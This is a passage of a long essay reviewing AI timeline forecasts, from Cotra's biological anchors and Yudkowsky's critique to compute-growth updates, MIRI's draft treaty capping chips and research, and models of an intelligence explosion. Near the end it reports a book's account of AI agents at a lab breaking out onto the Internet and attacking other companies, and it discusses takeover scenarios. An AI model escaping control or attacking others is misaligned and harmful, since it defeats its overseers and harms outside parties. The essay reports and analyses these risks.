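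The foundation Open Philanthropy was at first sceptical of such forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed them for the foundation in 2016 and put very little weight on extrapolating computing power to the level of the brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Forecasters who allowed extra years for software seemed to have guessed how many to add. His own 70% interval for when machines could do most human jobs ran from 10 to 120 years in the future.

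### Cotra's anchors

Four years later, Ajeya Cotra, at the same foundation, asked for comments on a forecast that quantified these doubts (*Draft report on AI timelines*, 2020). The forecast, usually called Biological Anchors, concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked in which year some project could afford to train a single model with that effect.

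Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) justifies the focus on computing power partly by how fast that power has grown. The computation used in training had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, far more than the measured gain from better algorithms.

The calculation starts from the brain. Joe Carlsmith's middle estimate was 10^15 operations per second, and Cotra allowed an AI ten times as much because engineers usually build less efficient things than evolution does. From scaling laws she estimated that a network of this size would need about 10^13 training examples. If each example lasts one second, and learning from it takes three times as much computation as processing it, the total is

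$$10^{16} \times 10^{13} \times 3 = 3 \times 10^{29}$$

or very roughly 10^30 operations.

One second per example is enough only if feedback on the model's performance arrives within a second. It does for a model that predicts the next word, but for one that learns to run a company, each result might take years. Cotra called this delay the effective horizon length, *H*, and measured it in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person would process in one second.

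$$\text{training operations} \approx H \times 10^{30}$$

*H* could be anything from 1 to 10^9 seconds (about 32 years), and Cotra considered it the largest source of uncertainty in the report. She divided the range into three parts and also included three estimates that reach a total in other ways.

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
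| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with results within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15–20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with results after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with results after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15–20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

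She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. (Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long one 20%, and Alexander gives the reverse.)

A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second performs 10^24 in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years. That is only about ten times what training GPT-3 took, and GPT-3 was far from transformative, so Cotra raised the lifetime anchor to 10^28. For evolution, she multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals alive at any moment and by 10^5 operations per second per animal. This treats every animal as a nematode worm, because there are too few larger animals to change the total much.

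Cotra then estimated when someone could pay. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so a training run of 10^33 would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. She expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen about a millionfold. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and its budget to double every two years after that, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. With 2.5 years for the algorithms, the effective compute that a project can afford, meaning physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grows after 2025 by

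$$2^{1/2.5} \times 2^{1/2} \times 2^{1/2.5} \approx 2.5 \text{ times a year}$$

until spending reaches its limit. This is the old picture of two crossing lines, now with a slope for the falling one. Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

Most of the guesses affected the forecast date less than one might expect. Alexander changed the weights on the anchors, cut the spending limit to a tenth, slowed the fall in prices and sped up the algorithms, and the median moved only to about 2065. With growth of 2.5 times a year, a thousandfold error in the compute requirement shifts the date by about seven and a half years. An error in the growth rate is more serious because it compounds every year.

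### Twenty watts

In December 2021 Yudkowsky replied with his imaginary dialogue, which opens with Moravec and ends with a spokesman for Open Philanthropy. He argued that both made the same mistake. They could graph the available computing power, but not the growth of knowledge or how much that knowledge reduces the computing power AGI needs. He thought a fact about the brain could not supply this missing information, because the brain is one design that evolution found, and engineers will find another.

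Yudkowsky compared forecasting AGI from computation to forecasting it from energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky thought they would use computation just as differently. He thought comparing their computation seems more sensible only because people know so little about how a brain computes or how the first AGI will.

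Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered that he would take a forecast in watts seriously under three conditions, which Astral Codex Ten quotes. AI would have to improve systematically as it used more power, and machines would have to be just approaching the brain's power consumption and just beginning to succeed at tasks such as vision, which had evolved over a long time. He thought all three were true of computation.

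Karnofsky has a good case for measuring progress in computing operations, since scaling laws connect computation with performance. But a scaling law does not show where on the curve a human brain would be, so Yudkowsky's objection still applies to the anchors, even if computation is the right measure.

### Would a new method overtake the calculation?

Cotra had included a term for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky thought it described the wrong kind of change. The term represented researchers training the same sort of network a little more efficiently each year. He expected them to look for the most efficient route to AGI and, given thirty years, to find a different method.

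Yudkowsky checked Cotra's estimated rate of progress against the past. If methods become twice as efficient every two to three years, they improved about fiftyfold from 2006 to 2021. With fifty times as much computation, the methods of 2006 should then have been able to match any AI of 2021. Methods from before the transformer should have needed only about twice as much computation as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to match it. He did not believe either claim. Later evidence mostly supports him, since Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone improved efficiency several hundredfold.

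Readers of the essay defended Cotra's approach in a discussion that Alexander summarised. Carl Shulman pointed out that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so hardware probably explained more of the progress. Mark Xu suggested that each method works well up to a certain amount of computation and then gives steeply diminishing returns, so new methods would matter mainly because they can use more computation. If people usually find a new method soon after the hardware for it exists, performance can follow computing power fairly smoothly even though the methods keep changing.

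According to Paul Christiano's figures for chess, a team could have won the 1995 world computer championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget with a modern program, or on much less than a thousandth with modern hardware. But practically no amount of hardware would have made the old program as good as those of 2015, so by that test software mattered more. Shulman and Xu's forecast, like Moravec's, depends on new methods arriving on time, and the chess figures cannot show that they will.

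A missing idea could also make AGI later than Cotra expected, but Yudkowsky argued that it would more likely be earlier. People who knew nothing about minds could in principle create one by rerunning evolution, which would take perhaps 10^43 operations, while people who understood minds completely could build one directly with something closer to the computation a single brain uses. As knowledge grows, the least computation that could feasibly produce AGI falls from the first amount towards the second, and the invention of modern neural-network training had already reduced it by about ten orders of magnitude. An estimate based on today's methods is therefore likely to be too high. Yudkowsky offered this argument mainly for people who insisted on using biology at all.

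He also suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. The spokesman in the dialogue objects that this is inconsistent, because if the compute-heavy method would never work, the amount of computing it uses may be too low an estimate of what AGI needs. Yudkowsky thought the objection had some merit and retreated to two separate claims, that the biological estimate is of very little use for predicting the date and that he expected AGI well before 2050 for other reasons.

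He mentioned mixture-of-experts as an idea that might reduce the computation needed for training, but he did not expect it to succeed. In this design, a network consists of smaller parts and uses only some of them at a time. DeepSeek-V3 is such a network, so it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Forecasts measured in operations were still useful in this case, because researchers could count the savings as algorithmic progress.

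Yudkowsky was also suspicious of Cotra's date, which was thirty years away. Charles Platt had said decades earlier that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years in the future, and Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's adjustable inputs had let her arrive at a number that sounded reasonable. The evidence for Platt's rule is mixed. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts and found a poor match, although the match improved once he left out every prediction later than 2100. The median of the remaining forecasts was 25 years away.

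### A bound instead of a date

Karnofsky's main defence of Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* was that Yudkowsky had criticised it for failing to do something it was not meant to do. He had made this argument in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. There he agrees that nobody is likely to build transformative AI by brute-force training on tasks that take years, that computing power is probably not the only obstacle, and that a breakthrough could make the whole calculation irrelevant. A reader of the report had compared Cotra's framework to climate models. Karnofsky rejected the comparison because a climate model is meant to include every major factor, while the report leaves out some that are certain to matter.

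He valued the report for showing when brute force would become affordable. If brute force can produce transformative AI at a known price, then transformative AI will probably exist by the time people can pay that price, even if nobody builds it that way. Cotra projects that by 2060 a project could afford to train a model ten times the size of a brain on tasks where each attempt takes an enormous number of operations, and that by 2100 it could afford as many operations as all animals in history have performed.

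Karnofsky turned this into probabilities, each with a range outside which he would find it hard to follow someone's reasoning.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

Most of what Yudkowsky wrote about new methods does not undermine the argument, since a method that needed less compute would only bring the date forward. His doubt that the compute-heavy route would work at all could undermine it. Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-3 with networks of the same general kind, which weakens that doubt, although they have also changed how they train these networks.

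The bound was less useful for estimating how soon transformative AI might come. Karnofsky saw little reason to put the probability of it arriving by 2036 above 50%. By February 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and later dates came mostly from people who expected deep learning to fail.

### The report card

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that built on Cotra's by adding a feedback loop, in which AI systems gradually take over the research that improves chips and algorithms. Progress therefore speeds up before AI can do everything, and this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) reports that the model takes about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within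 another year.

Nobody can score a date of 2043 or 2052 yet, but people can check the growth rates behind it. John Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, compared Davidson's with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander returned to the comparison a year later. If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, the time needed to cover a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, which is the size Alexander gives, is

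$$\text{years} = \frac{12}{\log_{10} g}$$

The two accounts use different figures. In the table, each pair shows what the forecasters expected and then what Epoch AI's data showed.

| | Physical computation, growth per year | Algorithms, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | 2.8, then 3.6 | 1.3, then 3.0 | 3.6, then 10.7 | 22, then 12 |
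| Crox | 1.9, then 4 | 1.3, then 3 | 2.5, then 12 | 30, then 11 |

Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations in 2020, twelve orders of magnitude below 10^35, which is in the middle of Cotra's anchors. If training compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year from 2020, it reaches 10^35 in 2042. If it grows by a factor of 10.7, it does so in 2032. Reaching 10^35 in 2050, Cotra's own median, takes growth by a factor of 2.5 a year, which suggests that Crox's lower figure is closer to what her model assumed for most of the period.

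Alexander concluded that the forecasters were close on spending and prices but badly wrong on algorithms. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall in growth, on a logarithmic scale, by his figures. By Crox's, they account for only a little over half, because physical computation also grew about twice as fast each year as the model assumed. Much of that growth came from companies deciding to spend more, which forecasters could not have predicted from trends in chip prices.

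### Why the estimate for algorithms was so low

Cotra had warned readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was the study that found that the required computation had fallen 44-fold since AlexNet, halving about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because image recognition has a clear measure of success that many researchers can work directly to improve, while nobody could work directly on reducing the computation needed for a transformative model.

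The correction went in the wrong direction. According to Alexander, later research found that progress looks much slower on easy tasks, where people have already made most of the obvious improvements, than on hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, while the best language models still had much room to improve.

Part of the error may also have come from the spending forecast. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a forecaster who underestimates spending will also underestimate algorithmic progress, and the two errors will multiply.

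Some critics had noticed the weak point early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had based this part of the forecast on one paper about image classifiers, though his main objection was that the model depended on Moore's law continuing. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also objected that she had used single numbers for the rates at which prices would fall and algorithms would improve. A range for each would have given more weight to early dates. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

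### A new anchor

The faster growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034 in Crox's version of Davidson's model, although Alexander's summary gives the impression that they moved it to 2030. Davidson had assumed that full automation would need 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2022, in line with Cotra's report, and Crox also cut this to 2 × 10^32.

He got the lower figure by looking at existing AI instead of the brain. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024, trained with about 10^27 effective operations, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes about six orders of magnitude more training. A system at 2.5% is already partway there, which puts the requirement for automating every task at 2 × 10^32 effective operations. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes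 together moved it to late 2028. Crox's scenarios ran from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

The 2.5% is a guess. Crox supported it with tests by the evaluation group METR, in which late-2024 systems matched human researchers at research engineering tasks when both had about four hours. But he admitted that the share was hard to ground in evidence and that 0.25% or 15% would change the forecast substantially. Davidson's six orders of magnitude are also a judgement, based partly on how animal behaviour varies with brain size. Still, people can test a claim about what existing systems can do and revise it every few months, which they could not do with a claim about evolution.

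Cotra's anchors turned out to matter less than one would expect from the long argument about them. AI could already do many tasks that take people hours, yet it was not transformative, so the shortest horizons were too short. Horizons of years looked unnecessary because people can divide most long projects into shorter pieces. According to Alexander, Cotra's estimate would hardly have changed if she had used only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

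Yudkowsky predicted a shift to new methods, but he thought AGI would probably arrive before 2050 with or without one, because either deep learning would succeed soon or researchers would have decades to find something better. Alexander judged that deep learning was on course to succeed soon. He saw one real change of direction after Cotra's report, around 2024, when models began to use much more computation while answering. This improved their performance on long tasks, but he did not think it was large enough to count as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had predicted. Cotra had moved her median forecast to 2040 by 2022.

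These revisions also broke Platt's pattern. The forecast date was 32 years away in 2020, 20 in 2023 and about five in 2025.

The rate of algorithmic progress is still the least certain part of the calculation. With Epoch AI's 2026 figures for physical computation and algorithms, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 to 250 a year, covering twelve orders of magnitude in 12 years at the lowest rate and five at the highest. If the highest rate had held since 2020, the gap would have closed in 2025. Nobody had transformative AI that year, so either progress was slower or the gap is larger than twelve orders of magnitude, and we can't tell which from a graph of computing power.

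## What did the early writers change their minds about?

Yudkowsky wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* to attack other people's forecasts, but he also admitted mistakes of his own in it, some of them about dates. In 1999, as a teenager, he had called 2020 the most realistic estimate for a seed AI to transcend humanity. Muehlhauser read a draft and thought it should acknowledge that forecast. Yudkowsky also had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005". In 2021 he still thought it had been reasonable to aim for 2005, because nobody in 1999 could rule out that a determined project would succeed. But he now thought that if someone had asked him for a date, the correct answer would have been "I don't know".

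Yudkowsky made a more important admission about his debate with Hanson. He had argued that a good AI design would work across many fields without much special tinkering for each. He had meant this as a lower bound, with AI designs generalising and scaling at least that well and possibly much better. Judging by how he felt when AlphaGo, AlphaZero, GPT-2 and GPT-3 appeared, he concluded that he "must've sorta forgot that". AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaZero used a single algorithm to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, starting from only the rules. The GPT models learned to translate, summarise and answer questions mostly by predicting text.

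These results went against Hanson's view even more than Yudkowsky had expected. But they also fit poorly with Yudkowsky's own view, because he had thought designers would need to understand intelligence in a way that the designers of these systems did not. In 1999 he had expected an AGI to learn a great deal, but to do so while it was thinking rather than in a separate training phase beforehand.

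He made a similar mistake in 2021, when he suspected that GPT-3's design would soon stop improving. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, he said in interviews that it had gone further than he thought this approach would, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

He had also not pictured AI staying near the human level for long, with uneven abilities. In 2021 he told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein was a little wider than he used to think. Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone, even after DeepMind had an algorithm that scaled. In 2023 he said that GPT-4 was staying in a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had imagined. He put this down to a bias in how he had pictured the future, since a machine with every ability is much easier to imagine than one with only some. The error matters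 for takeoff because people have more time to react if AI spends years near the human level.

### What he kept

Yudkowsky continued to believe that knowledge determines how much computing power AGI needs. His standard for how far progress could go was an imaginary textbook from the future that explains how to build an AI on a 1995 home computer.

He also gave another reason for his old view that a fast processor could do some of the brain's work with fewer operations. A computer that does 1,000 steps one after another can imitate a machine that does 1,000 steps at once, but the reverse is not generally true, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. The brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row when it recognises a face or catches a ball. This is a good argument that savings are possible, but it does not show how large they are or when somebody will find them.

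He also acknowledged that deep learning had removed the need for much of the knowledge that AI might have required. He had allowed for this in principle in 2006, when he warned that people might build AI by brute force without understanding it, but he was surprised by how far this particular method went.

Readers disagree about how wrong he had been about neural networks. In 2008 he mocked people who still marketed them as a revolutionary idea, and wrote that they too had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years. His defenders say he never denied that they could work and was wrong only about the timing. They say he objected mainly that nobody could see what went on inside neural networks, which would make them very hard to make safe. The comparison with alchemy in his 2006 draft is mostly about safety, but in his 2002 paper he also doubted that neural networks resembled a general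 mind.

In a 2023 talk, Yudkowsky offered a "wild guess" that something smarter than humanity would arrive after zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a critique of one of his interviews, interprets him as doubting that existing methods would scale to AGI, but expecting that the money flowing into AI might lead researchers to stumble on a method that would. By including zero in his guess, he conceded that AI might need no further breakthrough of that size. In 1999 he had denied that AI was a matter of a few simple principles and a lot of hardware.

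### From research on safe goals to limits on chips

When he drafted his chapter on AI risk in 2006, Yudkowsky was unwilling to campaign for controls on supercomputers. In March 2023, he called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted a cap on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, which governments would lower over the years as algorithms improved. In an interview that spring, he explained that AI systems would keep getting more capable under a fixed cap, only more slowly.

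In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that anyone who builds a superintelligence with methods like today's will cause human extinction. The book suggests making it illegal to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. A page on the book's website, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, estimates that nine of these chips, Nvidia's H100s, would cost at least $270,000. Nobody knows how large a data centre has to be before it becomes dangerous, so Yudkowsky and Soares preferred a limit that was probably too low.

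Two months later, researchers at the institute published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

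The draft would also ban research on the algorithms behind the most capable general models, and the ban might later extend to other approaches to AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. *Article VIII* of a draft treaty on the book's website already covers those other approaches, as well as more efficient chips and methods for training on ordinary consumer hardware.

Someone who thinks insight matters would want both limits, because AGI arrives when the line for available computing power crosses the line for the computing power AGI needs. A cap on chips and training runs keeps the first line low, but only a limit on research can keep the second from falling. Someone who thought the date depended on computing power alone could settle for the cap.

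Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. One is that steady progress reduces the computation needed to reach a given ability, which they assume falls by a factor of three every year. The chip limit for inspections falls at the same rate, so if the limit is 16 chips today, inspectors would have to worry about a single chip in about two and a half years.

The same assumption shows how quickly the limits on training would wear out. A run of 10^24 operations would take 16 chips more than six years, at the speed DeepSeek got from each of its chips. One of 10^22 would take about 24 days. If research continued, an ability that needs the first amount today would need only the second after

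$$\frac{\log 100}{\log 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

and a small group could then train it in under a month without breaking either limit. At the tenfold yearly progress that Anson Ho considered most likely, this would take two years. At the 2.1-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed from known inventions, it would take about six.

Gundlach's experiments also suggest that this calculation is somewhat too pessimistic. If part of the measured progress came from training larger models, a cap on size would also make the requirement fall more slowly.

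Another reason is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. The draft credits the transformer with a 7.2-fold saving, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, and warns that the next such idea might come with little notice. Gundlach and colleagues put the saving at about 350-fold at the scale of 2023 models, or more than five years of progress, which makes the argument stronger if they are right. *Why a research ban?*, also on the book's website, gives the same example of a single paper that made it practical to train useful AI on specialised chips. If a later paper did the same for widely available computers, any controls would have to be far more intrusive and would fail sooner.

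The remaining reason is that somebody might find an approach other than deep learning that needs far less computing power, and then the limits on training would not work at all. The institute would have recognised this reason in 2010.

Chips are much easier to control than research. Frontier AI takes thousands of expensive chips from a few suppliers, and inspectors can count them. Research is harder to control because a law can't stop scientists from thinking, and companies already keep many of their best methods secret. Scher and colleagues answer that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs use only methods from an approved list. This might work for improvements that someone has to test on a large computer. It would work less well for an idea that one person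 can test on a few chips, which is the most worrying case on the insight-centric view. The researchers concede that their plan may rely too heavily on AI continuing to need large amounts of computing power.

In 2010 the institute worked on Friendly AI research instead of a treaty. By 2025 it thought this research would probably not succeed in time. Deep learning had also made the most capable AI depend on a few very large collections of chips, which a treaty could restrict and which hardly existed in 2010. The draft treaty therefore exists partly because the compute-centric view proved more accurate than the institute expected.

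Limits on algorithms have also drawn support from people with other views of how AI progresses. Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that there was a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He wanted the labs to pause algorithmic progress until they could secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he said, China could steal them, and the labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

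### Bostrom and Hanson

Bostrom has moved furthest from his original question. In 1998 he asked when the hardware and software would be ready, but in his 2026 paper on timing he treats the date as something people can partly choose.

Hanson changed his mind less. In his 2023 essay *AI Risk, Again*, he still thought a sudden takeover by one AI would need several unlikely things to happen together. The AI would have to find a way of improving itself that was far better than any earlier method, and its owners would have to fail to notice or to act.

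Hanson argued in 2008 that information leaks too easily for one team to pull far ahead, and recent evidence supports him on the size of the lead. Scher and colleagues, who work at Yudkowsky's institute, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. However, Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once an AI can improve itself, and a six-month lead could matter a great deal if progress became much faster.

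### Who is still waiting for an idea?

Some people still hold something close to the original view that general AI depends mainly on insight. In June 2025 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, defended it in an essay called *Foom & Doom*. He argued that the brain runs a fairly simple learning algorithm, far more powerful than a language model's, that nobody has discovered yet.

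Byrnes's main evidence was that humans invented language, farming and science over thousands of years, with brains that hardly changed and no existing text to copy. Language models, by contrast, learn from text that humans wrote, and he did not expect them to match this feat however large they got. He thought an AI that used the brain's method could do it with very little computing power, perhaps a single gaming graphics card. He also guessed that once such an AI did anything impressive, it might be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away from superintelligence.

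Byrnes combined two older ideas with Yudkowsky's fast takeoff. Moravec had estimated that the brain performs 10^14 operations per second, about what a good graphics card can do, and Bostrom had argued in 1998 that a few learning rules might build most of an adult mind. If Byrnes is right, a hardware overhang has already built up, and limits on large training runs would miss the most dangerous project.

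One reader replied that if language models stalled, there would be no good reason to expect a replacement within five or ten years. People expect AGI soon because language models have done so well. Neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding a central algorithm, and there may not be one.

Another reader answered with an argument about computing power. A human brain may perform about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 in five years. Researchers could then afford, for the first time, to try many new designs that each use a lifetime's worth of computation. Moravec had made the same point with his aeroplane engines. But this reader gave only about a 20% chance of AGI within ten years if progress with language models stalled. The first reader also asked why a lifetime was the right comparison, when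 evolution had used vastly more data to design the brain.

A different objection is that neurons have a huge number of connections, many of them over long distances, while a graphics card is much better at arithmetic than at moving data between distant parts of a network. If intelligence depends on those connections, counting operations underestimates the hardware needed to copy the brain, and one or two chips won't be enough.

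None of these replies refutes Byrnes. The history of human invention is good evidence that a better learning method exists, because people are using one. It is weaker evidence that the method is simple, and almost no evidence of when anyone will find it.

Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, holds a milder version of the view. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) quotes him dividing recent history, give or take a few years, into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and another age of research from 2026. In the interview, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that models generalise much worse than people do, and that he did not believe a hundredfold increase in scale would change everything. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away.

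Sutskever still thought computing power mattered, and he expected an age of research "just with big computers". But he pointed out that AlexNet had needed only two graphics cards and that the original transformer experiments had used no more than 64 chips, so he thought a company could test an important idea without owning the largest computer in the world. His own company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, far less than the largest laboratories were spending, so this view is convenient for him, but it also agrees with the historical record.

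AI seemed to keep advancing the following year, without a pause for researchers to find new ideas. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how one of Anthropic's models reached the hacking ability of a national government by March 2026, and how AI agents at OpenAI broke out onto the Internet and attacked other companies that summer. Both companies were still building on language models, which is evidence against the view that this approach was about to stop producing progress. It is only weak evidence against Sutskever's view, because the companies were doing research as well as scaling, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed.

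### Right about the date, or right about the cause

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, once told Yudkowsky that, for all he knew, human-level AI might be thousands of years away. In *On being wrong about AI*, he says he was wrong not to take seriously the possibility that AI might transform civilisation within a decade. In his defence, he adds that Yudkowsky hadn't expected this to happen by scaling up neural networks either, and had thought that someone would discover a revolutionary "key". Aaronson was badly wrong about the date, and Yudkowsky was right to take early dates seriously, but the kind of discovery Yudkowsky expected has so far not been the main cause of progress.

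Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who began arguing early that larger networks would keep improving, called GPT-3 the decisive public evidence for the view of Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Legg had expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, partly because of the growth of computing power and partly because he thought discoveries in neuroscience would show how to build a mind. His reasoning about computing power has held up well, but the transformer owes very little to neuroscience.

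A roughly correct date is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understood what was happening. Two of Moravec's mistakes partly cancelled out, which he had no way to foresee. Leaving out training should have made his dates too early, and assuming that nobody would spend a fortune on computers for AI should have made them too late.

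## If AI systems supply the ideas, does computing power still set the pace?

Moravec, McCarthy and Bostrom all expected people to find the missing ideas. Once AI systems can do AI research, a company can use more computing power to run more copies of them and get more ideas. This may not settle the old dispute in Moravec's favour, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If a company runs a million AI researchers but has no more machines for experiments than before, most of the researchers may have to wait their turn. The pace of progress then depends on how much extra researchers help when the computing power for experiments stays the same.

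### Returns on thinking

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as an open question about returns on investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, and so think better. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether each round of improvement would be enough to sustain the next. He asked people on every side to write down the returns they assumed so that others could check them against history.

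Yudkowsky went back to Fermi's reactor, which had doubled its output every two minutes at *k* = 1.0006. About 0.6% of the neutrons in such a reactor come late, from the further decay of the split atoms. Without them, *k* was only 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI also has fast and slow ways to reinvest its gains. It can rewrite its software or get hold of existing computers quickly, but new chip factories take years. He expected the fast ways to be enough for an explosion. Later researchers mostly ask the narrower question of whether better software would be enough if the AI got no extra computers.

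Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", returns are logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in thinking adds the same small amount of progress, and millions of copies of a genius achieve little more than a single copy would. In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy, which he took to be roughly Hanson's view. In an "explosion", a single AI improves itself far faster than the economy around it grows.

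His main evidence for an explosion was that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that intelligence did not get drastically harder to improve, which counts against the fizzle. But it is little evidence of how fast an AI could test changes to itself.

Adding more minds does not always produce better results either. In *New report*, a summary of the paper, Yudkowsky cited Kasparov's chess victory over "The World", a large crowd of opponents. One reader replied that computers divide up a search much better than people do, so a crowd of AIs doing research might waste less effort than a crowd of humans.

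### A hundred times as many researchers

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with this formula:

$$R = \left(a K^{\rho} + (1-a) L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here *R* is the total research effort, *K* is the computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour (human or AI), and *a* is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *σ* is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, the scarcer input puts an upper limit on *R*.

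Suppose that *K*, *L* and *R* all start at 1 and that *a* is one half. Labour then rises a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. For an easy case of substitution (*σ* = 2) and a hard one (*σ* = 0.5), the formula gives

$$R = (0.5 + 0.5 \times \sqrt{100})^2 \approx 30, \qquad R = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/100} \approx 2$$

The table adds two cases in between and a much larger rise in labour.

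| Elasticity *σ* | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

In the hard case, an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers only doubles the research effort, and after that a company can speed up research only by buying more computers. Computing power would then set the pace, as in the compute-centric view, even with no shortage of intelligence. But a ceiling can still allow a large acceleration. At *σ* = 0.7, research could go five times as fast, making ten years of progress in two.

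A single rise in labour is not an explosion, though. For that, better algorithms have to keep producing more research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the quality of algorithms, *A*, as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi} R^{\lambda}$$

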